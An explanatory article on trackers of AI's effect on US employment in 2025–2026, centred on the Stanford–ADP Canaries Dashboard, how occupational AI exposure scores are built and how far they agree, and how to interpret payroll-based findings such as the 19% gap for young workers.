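# The Stanford–ADP AI Economic Indicators and other trackers of AI's effect on jobs, 2025–2026

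## What the AI Economic Indicators are and what a job tracker can measure

The AI Economic Indicators are free online dashboards about the effect of artificial intelligence on work, productivity and growth, mostly in the United States. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched them on 10 June 2026. They are among several trackers that universities, companies and governments started in 2025 and 2026. A tracker is a regularly updated measure of AI's spread or its possible effect on jobs, based on payroll records, surveys, unemployment claims or logs from AI products.

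The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) said it launched the indicators because official statistics predate a technology that can change a job task by task, and so may miss a real shift, for better or worse, or show it only long after it happened. The lab's director, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, said that "we are flying blind" and that anecdotes and lagging indicators were not enough.

The best-known part of the project grew out of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which reported a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Critics replied that interest rates, over-hiring at technology firms or remote work could explain the fall (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'It's not going away'*). Monthly updates can show whether the pattern fades after the paper's data end.

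### Three dashboards, one of them with ADP

The AI Economic Indicators suite belongs to the Stanford lab. ADP Research, the economics arm of the largest payroll processor in the United States, is the lab's partner on only one of the three dashboards. In *Taking the guesswork out of AI prognostications*, ADP's chief economist, Richardson, describes that dashboard as "one in a set" that Stanford has built.

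The Canaries Dashboard, the joint Stanford–ADP tracker, follows monthly employment at a sample of firms that use ADP's payroll service, split by workers' age and by the AI exposure of their occupations. The Transformation Tracker follows 12 economy-wide series, such as productivity growth and the share of income that goes to capital, for signs that AI is setting off explosive economic growth. The Adoption Monitor collects other researchers' surveys of how many workers and firms use AI.

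Early coverage refers to the Transformation Tracker by its earlier name, "Takeoff Tracker". The June version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the research note that came with the launch, uses the earlier name throughout. The lab had changed the name by the 10 August revision, but the note's 12 indicators and their readings did not change.

The project page for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* lists five guiding questions, which cover more than the dashboards do so far.

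| Guiding question | What the present dashboards offer |
|---|---|
| How does AI affect employment and wages across occupations and groups of workers? | The Canaries Dashboard, for employment; its charts do not cover wages |
| Do these effects reach broader measures such as productivity and GDP? | The Transformation Tracker |
| Do standard economic measures capture AI's benefits to consumers? | Nothing yet |
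| How are the skills that employers require changing? | Nothing direct |
| How, and how much, do people use AI to complement or replace human labor? | The Adoption Monitor for how much; the Canaries Dashboard, with usage data from the AI company Anthropic, for how |

The third question concerns consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. A free chatbot that saves someone an afternoon adds nothing to GDP directly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has a separate project, GDP-B, for such gains. The team plans to add it to a later version of the Transformation Tracker, according to *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), the page behind the tracker. The fourth question is harder to classify. A fall in the number of young employees may well reflect weaker hiring, but headcounts don't show which skills employers wanted.

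### Who pays, and what ADP has to do with the lab

The project page lists three philanthropic organizations as funders: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Siegel Family Endowment. It also lists "other individual donors", but no companies.

The lab as a whole takes corporate support. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Support* page lists Google, DeepMind and Microsoft, which sell AI products, and Automatic Data Processing (ADP) among its supporters. ADP is also one of five companies in the lab's *Corporate Affiliate Program*, which costs $50,000 a year. Affiliates that give extra money may ask for it to go to a particular research area or professor, but the program's director makes the final decision. The results go to all members and the public.

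ADP Research and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab worked together before the dashboard existed. In 2022 they developed a new method for the ADP National Employment Report, a frequent estimate of private-sector employment, according to ADP Research's *Partnerships* page. In the November 2025 version of the canaries paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues thank ADP for access to the data and the lab for financial support. Brynjolfsson also has a commercial interest in the field. His biography in the lab's *Tracking AI's Impact* (2026) lists him as a co-founder of Workhelix, a company that measures AI for businesses.

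The data tie probably matters more than the financial one. A $50,000 fee is small for a university laboratory, but the Canaries Dashboard could not exist without ADP's records, and an outsider who doubts one of its charts cannot recompute it without them.

### The trackers of 2025 and 2026

The Stanford suite arrived late in a crowded year and a half. The main dates are these:

- 2025: Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, starts the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the job tasks people bring to Claude. A later edition appears in March 2026.
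- 26 August 2025: the first version of the canaries paper comes out.
- October 2025: the Budget Lab at Yale publishes its first report on AI and the labor market, one of the works that SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* cites for fairly stable employment in exposed occupations. (SIEPR is the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, a co-sponsor of the lab.)
- June 2026: California's tracker, which relies on unemployment claims, appears.
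- 10 June 2026: the AI Economic Indicators go live.

A month later, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) instead compiled publicly available data series, many of them official, in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note from the Federal Reserve. They attached the data so that anyone can extend the compilation.

These efforts often seem to contradict one another. Some of the contradictions are real, but many come from comparing numbers that measure different things.

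### Exposure, adoption and usage

AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone in that occupation uses it. Adoption is whether a worker or firm uses AI at all, which they usually report in a survey. Usage is what people do with an AI product, as recorded by the company that runs it.

Soto and colleagues describe a sequence in which AI first gets more capable and cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and measurable effects on productivity and jobs come last. A firm can stall at any point. To extend AI from an isolated task to a whole workflow, a firm has to fit it into its own systems, at a cost that the Fed note calls hard to observe. After that, the firm still pays each time the model runs. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) lists limited access, integration costs and low demand among the reasons a task that suits AI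 may still be done without it.

There is some direct evidence that time alone will not close the gap. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) uses the instruction files that people write for AI agents and post on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and finds that the occupations best placed to automate their work are not the ones doing it. Measures of exposure also differ in the strength of their evidence. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) notes that most scores depend on what annotators think AI could do, whereas a newer measure, the Remote Labor Index, is based on what AI systems have been shown to do.

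An invented occupation shows the difference. Suppose that 1,000 people worked as permit clerks in November 2022 and that 1,000 still do today. They read applications, check them against a list of rules and write letters to the applicants. A language model could do or speed up most of this, so the occupation ranks near the top for exposure. But the clerks' files are in an old system that no AI product connects to, and the law requires a clerk's signature on every decision. In a survey, only 50 of the clerks report using AI, which is 5% adoption. The AI companies' logs contain a modest number of conversations about permits, some of which may come from applicants.

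All of those readings are correct. Someone who saw only the exposure score might think the clerks were about to lose their jobs, and someone who saw only the headcount might think AI was useless for permits.

Surveys of AI adoption can count either firms or workers, and the results can be very different. For example, if one firm has 910 employees, nine others have ten each, and only the large one uses AI, then 10% of the firms have adopted AI, but 91% of the workers are at a firm that has. This is one reason published rates differ so much. SIEPR puts the Census Bureau's estimate at about 20% of firms, while Ramp, an expense-management company with many technology firms among its customers, reports that over 50% of its clients pay for AI. A high rate also doesn't imply heavy use, since a firm where one person tries a chatbot once may count the same as one that has reorganized around AI.

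Usage records don't depend on people remembering or reporting their AI use accurately, but they cover only one product's customers. *Who Delegates to AI?* also points out that a log can show that someone used AI, but not that the person has come to rely on it.

### Jobs, hires and departures

The number of people in an occupation is a stock. Hiring and separations (people quitting, retiring or losing their jobs) are the flows that change it.

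Suppose 150 of the permit clerks leave in an ordinary year and the offices hire 150 replacements. If 150 leave the next year but the offices hire only 100, the number of clerks falls from 1,000 to 950 without anyone losing a job. If most new clerks are in their early twenties, the 50 people who weren't hired are mostly young, and older clerks are little affected.

AI may affect jobs mainly by reducing hiring rather than by causing layoffs. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the revised canaries paper, traces the adjustment mainly to reduced hiring of young workers. Soto and colleagues read the early evidence the same way. Layoff notices and most unemployment claims follow separations. A graduate who was never hired does not appear in a layoff notice and usually has no previous job on which to base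 a claim. A month with few layoffs is therefore weak evidence against an effect on entry-level jobs.

### Levels, changes and gaps

The same payroll records can show growth or decline, depending on the period measured. In the most exposed occupations in the Canaries sample, employment fell by 0.2% over the year to April 2026, according to Lichtenberg, but it had grown by an average of 1.1% a year since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Compounded over about three and a half years, that average puts employment roughly 4% above its starting level, with all of the net growth coming before the final year.

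Lichtenberg and Richardson both misstate the growth figure for exposed occupations. They write that annual employment growth "has increased" by 1.1%, which would mean that growth sped up. The lab's research note says that employment is growing at 1.1% a year.

A third kind of figure compares one group with another. The revised canaries paper reports as its headline result that, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be had it grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. This does not mean that a fifth of the jobs disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed group and rose by about 10% in the less exposed group. If both groups start at 100, they end at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Almost half of the gap therefore comes from job growth among young workers in the less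 exposed occupations.

### How often and how late

A tracker's update interval is the time between releases, and its delay is the time between an event and its appearance in the data. The Canaries Dashboard is updated monthly, but at its launch on 10 June the data ran only to April, a delay of about six weeks. Layoffs that began in May could not have appeared in it. The Adoption Monitor opened on the same day with several surveys, and one of its sources, a Pew Research Center article from June 2025, was already about a year old.

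The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which relies on tax data, covers almost all American employment but comes out every three months. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Canaries Dashboard provides data faster, but the lab says on the dashboard's page that its sample represents neither the whole labor market nor all of ADP's clients. It recommends using the sample as a complement to representative data.

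### Correlation and attribution

The same page says that the dashboard measures a correlation between exposure and employment, not a causal link. Attribution, the claim that AI caused a change, requires an estimate of what would have happened without AI, which a chart of two diverging lines does not provide. For example, the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. If the occupations most exposed to AI were also the most sensitive to higher interest rates, their employment would have fallen behind even without AI.

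ADP describes the dashboard less carefully. Richardson writes that "it has already shown us AI's effects on software development" and other exposed occupations. The dashboard shows that young software developers' employment fell after ChatGPT appeared. AI may have contributed to that decline, but the dashboard was not designed to establish whether it did.

Flat employment is ambiguous too. If AI let each permit clerk handle twice as many applications, permit offices might need half as many clerks, or they might cut their fees, attract twice as many applicants and keep all their clerks. The lab acknowledges in its research note that its exposure measures leave out how lower prices increase demand, so even a perfect estimate of what AI can do in an occupation would not show whether the occupation will grow or shrink.

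## How an occupation gets an AI exposure score

Payroll records and unemployment claims list people's occupations but not what AI could do in them, so the trackers at Stanford, at Yale and in California use the same set of scores to add that information. The scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023). Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The trackers usually cite it as a 2024 paper because it appeared in *Science* that year.

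### From tasks to a score

The raw material is O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes each occupation as a list of tasks. The version that Eloundou and colleagues used has 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. Each task gets one of three labels:

- **Direct exposure:** with a language model alone, for instance through ChatGPT, a person could do the task in half the time or less.
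- **Exposure with added software:** the model alone would not save that much time, but software built on top of it could.
- **No exposure:** neither would halve the time.

The quality has to stay the same, meaning that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model was used. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary and chose it partly because raters find it easy to interpret.

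The score that the trackers use, called β (beta), combines the labels:

β = share of tasks directly exposed + 0.5 × share exposed with added software

Suppose a housing adviser's job has ten tasks. A language model alone could halve the time for three of them: drafting letters to landlords, summarizing tenancy agreements and explaining the rules in plain language. Halving the time for four more would also take software with access to the adviser's case files. The last three, such as visiting homes, are not exposed. Then β = 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

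An occupation also scores 0.5 if five of its ten tasks are directly exposed and the other five are unexposed, or if all ten need software that nobody has built yet. The adviser's score therefore doesn't mean that AI could do half of the job.

In practice, Eloundou and colleagues give an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplemental ones. If the adviser's three directly exposed tasks are core and the other seven are supplemental, β rises to 8/13, or about 0.62. California's tracker instead weights each task by its importance rating in O\*NET.

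The 0.5 in the formula is a judgment about how much credit to give to software that may not exist. *Who Counts as Exposed?*, from researchers at MIT, varies that credit and recalculates how many Americans work in occupations that score above 0.5. The total is 5.5 million with no credit for added software, 36.2 million with the usual half credit and 74.1 million with full credit.

### Who rated the tasks

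Eloundou and colleagues collected one set of ratings from GPT-4 and another from themselves and contractors who had reviewed language models' output for OpenAI. The human raters knew the models well but, as the authors concede, had no experience of most of the occupations.

The human raters and GPT-4 agreed on direct exposure for 80.8% of tasks, but they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, because each marked only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed. The correlation between the two sets of labels was 0.22 for direct exposure and 0.59 for β. Average scores for whole occupations match better, but the two lists of the five most exposed occupations have none in common. The human raters' list includes survey researchers, writers and interpreters, while GPT-4's includes mathematicians, blockchain engineers and court reporters.

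The Canaries Dashboard largely follows the method of the canaries paper, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues use GPT-4's exposure ratings. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) probably uses GPT-4's ratings too, although it describes them as human judgments with ChatGPT as a tie-breaker. Its highest score is 100%, for mathematicians, as on GPT-4's list, while the human raters gave no occupation more than about 84%.

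### Scores based on usage

A score can also be based on what people do with an AI product. California uses both kinds of score. It calls β potential exposure, and it takes a measure of "observed exposure" from the first Anthropic Economic Index, for which Anthropic sorted Claude conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 by O\*NET task. Hyman and colleagues take each task's share of all conversations, divide it equally among the occupations that have that task, and add up the shares for each occupation.

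The result is a relative measure. If everybody used Claude twice as much for everything, no occupation's score would change. It also reflects who Anthropic's customers are, and many of them write software. Five of California's ten highest-scoring occupations on β show how different the two measures can be:

| Occupation | Potential exposure (β) | Observed exposure (share of Claude usage) |
|---|---|---|
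| Mathematicians | 100.0% | 0.36% |
| Computer programmers | 95.0% | 6.16% |
| Telephone operators | 89.5% | 0.00% |
| Data entry keyers | 89.3% | 0.02% |
| Statistical assistants | 89.1% | 3.35% |

In March 2026 Anthropic published a different measure, also called "observed exposure". It estimates how much of an occupation's work time goes to tasks for which Claude already has substantial work-related usage. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it 0.5 or higher. Fully automated usage gets full weight and complementary usage gets half.

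Seven of the housing adviser's ten tasks could count, because they are exposed either directly or with added software. Claude's records might show enough work-related usage for four of those seven, two of them fully automated and two complementary. If all ten tasks take equal time, the occupation would then score (2 + 2 × 0.5)/10, or 30%.

On this measure computer programmers score 75% and data entry keyers 67%, while 30% of American workers are in occupations that score zero. Data entry scores very low in California's version and near the top in Anthropic's. Some of the difference may reflect real growth in usage over a year, and the newer data also include traffic from businesses that connect Claude to their own software. But much of it comes from how the scores are calculated, because a job with one main task can make up a tiny share of Claude use even if Claude can handle most of that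 job.

Anthropic puts the theoretical exposure of computer and mathematical occupations as a group at 94% and their actual coverage, by Claude alone, at 33%. Hyman and colleagues repeated their main analysis with the March 2026 measure and still found no break in the trend of claims.

### How far the scores agree

Hyman and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between California's two measures. It rises to 0.63 when the observed measure is the share of an occupation's tasks with any Claude usage. *Who Counts as Exposed?* finds a correlation of 0.64 between β and Anthropic's 2026 measure across 756 occupations.

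That last figure overstates the agreement, because Anthropic uses Eloundou and colleagues' ratings to decide which tasks can count. For the same reason, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) rejects a similar hybrid score as independent evidence of adoption. The unfiltered usage data are better evidence, and they support the ratings. Anthropic reports that tasks rated as directly exposed account for 68% of Claude usage, and tasks rated as unexposed for only 3%.

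The ratings are much worse at telling one exposed task from another. *Who Counts as Exposed?* tests how well they identify tasks with substantial Claude usage among those that score at least 0.5. The ratings get 0.543, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) builds a new exposure measure and finds that its correlation with β is about 0.92. The correlation drops to around 0.4 among tasks that pass the paper's test of physical feasibility.

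Most of the agreement among the scores comes from rating office work as exposed and physical work as not exposed. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, goes further and argues that β is largely a relabeled measure of jobs' cognitive content. If that is right, anything that has hurt office work since 2022 could look like an effect of AI in a tracker that groups occupations by β. Comparing office jobs with one another would be more convincing, but the scores are least reliable for those comparisons.

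### What grouping does

The Canaries Dashboard doesn't use the scores directly. It ranks more than 730 occupations by β and cuts the ranking into five groups with equal numbers of occupations, so an occupation with 50 workers takes up as much room in the ranking as one with 50,000. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab gives each group's share of employment in the sample in November 2022:

| Exposure quintile | Share of sample employment |
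|---|---|
| Least exposed | 6.4% |
| Second | 13.7% |
| Third | 13.9% |
| Fourth | 27.7% |
| Most exposed | 38.3% |

Of the 4.6 million workers in the sample, about 1.8 million were in the most exposed "fifth" and about 300,000 in the least exposed. Part of this imbalance comes from the sample, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues find has a larger share of workers in highly exposed occupations than national surveys do.

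Occupations are weighted equally only when they are divided into quintiles. Within each quintile, the dashboard adds up workers, so large occupations have the most influence on the employment index. The least exposed quintile is also small enough that a few employers can affect its results, especially for young workers. Early-career workers made up 7.4% of the sample. If they were spread evenly, only about 22,000 of them would be in that quintile.

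The 19% gap in the canaries paper partly avoids this problem because it compares the top two quintiles with the bottom three. But the "more exposed" group then covers 66% of the sample's employment, so it includes far more than a few unusually vulnerable jobs.

Other trackers set different thresholds for high exposure. California counts the quarter of unemployment claims with the highest scores as highly exposed, which puts the threshold at a β of 0.49. The housing adviser, at 0.5, would just qualify, but would probably be in the fourth quintile of Stanford's ranking, since about a quarter of the occupations in Eloundou and colleagues' summary score 0.5 or higher.

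California also has to translate the scores into an older and coarser set of occupation codes. One code covers both statistical assistants, who score 0.89, and stock clerks, who score 0.18, so everyone with that code gets 0.53. This blending makes a real difference between high- and low-exposure workers harder to detect.

### Old ratings and new models

The raters in 2023 had to imagine a language model of the GPT-3.5 generation. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that such scores lose validity quickly as models advance. Researchers could update the scores by asking newer models to rate the tasks again, but the ratings differ from model to model.

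Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same instructions and tasks to three models newer than GPT-4 and found a 3.6-fold spread in average exposure. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, written by one of the three for IZA World of Labor, reports that the share of occupations with high direct exposure ran from 14% to 51%, depending on whether GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 or Claude 4.5 did the rating. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* gives the example of accountants, whom Claude 4.5 rates as highly exposed and Gemini 2.5 ranks much lower. Progress in AI could explain why a newer model finds more exposure than GPT-4 did, but it can't explain this disagreement between two newer models.

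The choice of rater can also change conclusions about jobs. Yin and colleagues estimated the link between exposure and employment across counties. The estimate was negative and statistically significant with one model's ratings, but positive and not statistically significant with another's.

Scores were more stable in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, where three 2026 models used a different set of instructions and gave average occupation scores of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. The wording of the 2023 instructions may therefore explain some of the instability.

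*Who Counts as Exposed?* had seven models re-rate the tasks using recent news and research, then weighted their ratings to fit Claude usage. Some occupations' scores changed a lot. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and the score for general pediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. The overall ranking changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the old and new scores.

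That is fairly reassuring for the Canaries Dashboard, which needs only the ranking. An advantage of the 2023 ratings is that nobody can have adjusted them to fit what happened to jobs afterwards, whereas usage scores change with every release. The age of the ratings is a bigger problem for claims about how many millions of workers are exposed.

### Replacement, help and demand

Eloundou and colleagues deliberately don't distinguish between AI that replaces a worker and AI that helps one, so a task done in half the time gets the same label either way. The Canaries Dashboard therefore adds a second grouping of occupations, based on how much of each occupation's Claude usage Anthropic classifies as automation or as complementary. Anthropic also addresses the problem by giving complementary usage half weight, though the exact weight is an assumption.

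Even a score that was accurate on this point would leave out demand. Suppose AI cuts the labor needed for each unit of output by 10% and the price also falls by 10%. If customers then buy 5% more, employment falls by 5.5%, because 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945. If they buy 15% more, employment rises by 3.5%. The price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price, is −0.5 in the first case and −1.5 in the second.

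OpenAI's AI Jobs Transition Framework tries to include this, and the Stanford lab plans to explore its data as an alternative measure. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, starts from Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings and adds two questions. One is whether the job needs a human because of the law, personal relationships or physical work. The other is how much demand would grow if the output became cheaper. The answers sort American occupations into four groups:

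| Group | Share of jobs | Theoretical exposure | Exposure realized in ChatGPT usage | Change in unemployment rate, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk: exposed, little need for a human, too little extra demand | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | +0.3 points |
| Will reorganize: exposed, needs a human, too little extra demand | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | +0.3 points |
| Grow with AI: exposed, enough extra demand | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | +0.3 points |
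| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | +0.6 points |

The framework is right to consider demand, but its demand estimates are guesses by a language model. Richmond had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models judge whether each occupation needs a human and estimate how demand would respond to a 10% price cut. Richmond calls these elasticities the least directly observed part of the framework. They are "largely consistent" with the economics literature, according to the report, but the model's estimates for teachers range from −0.3 to −0.45, while the study of Wisconsin teachers that Richmond cites for comparison found −0.72.

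Richmond also checks the groups against ChatGPT usage and finds about three times as much in high-risk jobs as in jobs under less immediate pressure. But theoretical exposure is also about three times as high in high-risk jobs. Realized exposure is 22% to 31% of theoretical exposure in all four groups, and the proportion is highest in the jobs that are expected to grow. The usage data therefore support the original exposure ratings more than they support the two added questions.

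Unemployment has not followed the framework's groups so far either, as the rate rose most in the occupations where the framework predicts the least change. This is weak evidence against the framework, because two years is a short time and an occupation's unemployment rate, like unemployment claims, misses young people who were never hired.

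## Payroll records: the Canaries Dashboard

The Canaries Dashboard combines the exposure ranking with a monthly count of workers on ADP payrolls. ADP runs payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million people in the United States, about one worker in six. The dashboard uses fewer than a fifth of these workers, and how the lab selects them affects what its charts can show.

### From payroll records to an index

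The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* covers only firms with ADP employment records over the past five years, and only workers whose ADP records link them to an occupation code. The launch release, which covered the five years to April 2026, included 25,000 firms. In November 2022, these firms employed 4.6 million workers with occupation codes, in more than 730 occupations.

ADP's researchers assign each job title to a government occupation code using job descriptions and industry data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose method the lab largely follows, describe a list of over 7,000 standardized titles, such as "Search engine optimization specialist". About 30% of the workers in the sample have no title on record.

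The lab sorts the remaining workers by age and by the exposure quintile of their occupation, and calculates an employment index for each group:

index = the group's employment in a given month ÷ its employment in November 2022

An index of 0.88 means the group is 12% smaller than when ChatGPT came out. The index follows an age group rather than a fixed set of people. A programmer who was 24 in November 2022 counted as early-career then, but was in the group aged 26 to 30 by 2026.

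The five-year window moves forward by a month with each release. A firm that closes or leaves ADP therefore disappears from the whole history, so a new release can change old readings. Unless the lab changes the method, the index will also lose its base month when the data reach November 2027, because the window will then start in December 2022.

### Who is missing

The five-year rule excludes new firms, firms that closed and firms that switched to or from another payroll provider. Suppose ten firms in a town employ 100 people each. One closes, and the other nine hire 60 of its workers. Employment in the town falls from 1,000 to 960, but in a balanced sample of the nine remaining firms it rises from 900 to 960, or by almost 7%.

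The real sample seems to have this bias. In the balanced sample Brynjolfsson and colleagues use for their paper, employment grew 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the 3.1% growth in official figures for all nonfarm jobs. When they let firms enter and leave the sample, employment in the ADP data fell 3.7%, probably more because ADP's client list changed than because of the economy.

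This bias affects comparisons between exposure groups less than it affects growth rates. If surviving firms grow faster in every kind of job, most of the bias cancels out when groups are compared. But it still affects the finding that the most exposed occupations are still growing. Employment in the most exposed quintile rose by about 4% in the paper's sample, but it would have risen by about 1% if the whole sample had grown only as fast as national employment.

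The comparisons could still be off if graduates who would once have joined a large bank now join startups outside the sample. The charts would then show a loss of exposed jobs that hasn't happened in the economy as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this concern, and they find similar patterns when firms can enter and leave the sample. But few firms in their sample have under ten employees, so the test can't fully rule out the problem.

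ADP handles the problem differently in its better-known National Employment Report, which draws on weekly payroll data for more than 26 million private-sector employees (ADP, 2025) and does not require five years of records or an occupation code. ADP's clients tend to grow faster than other businesses, so the company uses official job counts to adjust their growth rates downward, as ADP Research's *Jobs and data* explains. The Canaries sample has no such correction yet, though the lab says future versions will use "an expanded and reweighted sample". For now, the National Employment Report is the better guide to total employment, and the dashboard is useful for its detail on ages and occupations.

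Excluding workers without an occupation code can also distort the index. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that missing codes spiked in September and October 2025, which looks like a fall in employment in a sample that drops uncoded workers. They found no notable difference between age groups in how the share of missing codes changed over time, but larger differences between industries.

### The readings so far

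The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported average yearly growth since November 2022 in its launch note. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly post that ADP Research began in July 2026, instead compares each month with the same month a year earlier. The table adds figures from Richardson's next post, the *Canaries Dashboard* for July.

| Group | Yearly average, Nov 2022 to Apr 2026 | Year to June 2026 | Year to July 2026 |
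|---|---|---|---|
| All ages, most exposed | +1.1% | −0.2% | +0.1% |
| All ages, least exposed | +2.0% | +0.6% | +1.1% |
| Ages 22–25, most exposed | −3.8% | −4.3% | −3.0% |
| Ages 22–25, least exposed | +2.0% | flat | flat |
| Ages 26–30, most exposed | not given | −2.6% | −2.1% |
| Ages 26–30, least exposed | not given | +0.9% | +1.8% |

Across all ages, annual employment growth differs by about one percentage point between the most and least exposed occupations. The gap is much larger among early-career workers. Their average growth rates, compounded over the 41 months to April 2026, imply that their employment fell by about 12% in the most exposed occupations and rose by about 7% in the least exposed.

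ADP's headlines overstate the significance of the monthly changes. Employment in exposed occupations "contracted in June" and "rose slightly in July", but the two readings differ by 0.3 percentage points. The posts give no margin of error, and the set of firms changes a little with each release.

Richardson also counts 34 straight months of contraction for exposed early-career workers, starting in October 2023. These seem to be months when employment was lower than a year earlier, not necessarily lower than the month before.

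Young workers in the least exposed occupations have stopped gaining jobs, which is partly why the gap between them and the most exposed group is widening more slowly. Since 2022 the most exposed group had fallen behind by an average of 5.8 percentage points a year, but the difference was 4.3 points over the year to June 2026 and 3 points over the year to July.

The dashboard also charts four occupations. Software developers and customer service representatives, both in the most exposed quintile, show clear declines in employment at ages 22 to 25, smaller declines in the next age group and growth among older workers. Stock clerks, in the second least exposed quintile, show little relationship between age and employment. Employment of home health aides, whose work is mostly physical and personal, has grown most among the youngest workers. These examples fit the general pattern, but the lab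 picked them, and several hundred other occupations have no chart.

### The release record

The lab says on the dashboard's page that it updates the results monthly, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the promise in August. The known dates are these:

| Date in 2026 | Release | Latest month of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Launch | April |
| 22 July | Dashboard update, with a post on the June figures from ADP Research | June |
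| Undated | Post on the July figures from ADP Research | July |
| 21 October | Dashboard update | Not stated |

The page shows only the date of its latest update, so there may have been other updates between July and October. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab listed that date as 21 October on both 19 November and 5 December. By 5 December, 45 days had passed, so the monthly update was late.

The June figures appeared about three weeks after the end of the month, compared with about six weeks for the April figures released at launch. Few other sources offer this much detail about occupations so soon.

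The text of the October update to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* is less current than its date suggests, although the charts have changed since July. The text gives no headline figures, and its growth rates for women and men, including those for "the past year", are identical to those in the 22 July version. ADP's July readings are therefore the newest headline figures available.

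### How 11% down and 10% up make 19%

The project's best-known number comes from the August 2026 revision of the canaries paper, not from the dashboard. The paper uses a slightly different sample, limited to full-time workers under 70 at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It also fills in many missing occupation codes from the same workers' earlier or later records.

Early-career employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. The 19% figure is how far employment in the two most exposed quintiles fell short of what it would have been if it had kept pace with the other three (1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.19).

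For every 1,000 early-career workers in the paper's sample in November 2022, about 570 were in the two most exposed quintiles and 430 were in the other three. By June 2026, the more exposed group had shrunk to 507 and the less exposed group had grown by 10% to 473, so total employment had fallen by only 2%, to 980. If the more exposed group had also grown by 10%, it would have reached 627, 120 more than it did.

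So the exposed occupations lost 63 jobs, and the 19% refers to a shortfall of 120. The larger number depends on the assumption that, without whatever caused the gap, young people's jobs would have grown as fast in exposed occupations as in less exposed ones, such as freight handlers, nursing assistants, restaurant cooks and registered nurses. Comparing the two groups is a reasonable way to describe what happened, but it doesn't measure how many jobs young people would otherwise have had in the exposed occupations.

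The size of the gap doesn't depend much on where the paper draws the line between more and less exposed occupations. The most exposed quintile alone trails the least exposed by 18 to 21 percentage points, depending on the sample. The decline is also spread across many occupations rather than concentrated in a few large ones. Early-career employment rose in about 60% of occupations in the least exposed quintile but in only about 30% in the most exposed. In the most exposed quintile, young workers' employment fell in every region, by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South.

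Older workers do not show a similar pattern. Employment among those aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10%, which is within the range for less exposed workers.

The treatment of missing codes has a larger effect than Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest. With their preferred method, early-career employment in the most exposed quintile is 12% below its November 2022 level. The fall is 8% if they leave out uncoded workers, as the dashboard does, and 7% if they fill in codes only from earlier records. They call the declines with filled-in codes "slightly larger" and conclude that the choice doesn't drive their findings. The choice doesn't change the direction of the result, but a 12% fall is 50% larger than an 8% fall.

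Part of the difference may come from filling in workers' missing codes from later records. A code missing in November 2022 can be filled in from any of the next 43 months, but June 2026 has no later records to draw on. This may raise the starting count more than the final one. If it does so equally in all occupations, every group looks worse, but the gap between them stays about the same.

### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not a series

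The three published versions of the paper had headline figures of 13%, 16% and 19%. The first two measure something different from the third, so the rising figures don't show a steady deterioration.

| Version of the paper | Data through | Headline | What it measures | Kept-pace gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Decline after adjusting for firm-level shocks | 15% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Decline after adjusting for firm-level shocks | not given |
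| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Kept-pace gap | 19% |

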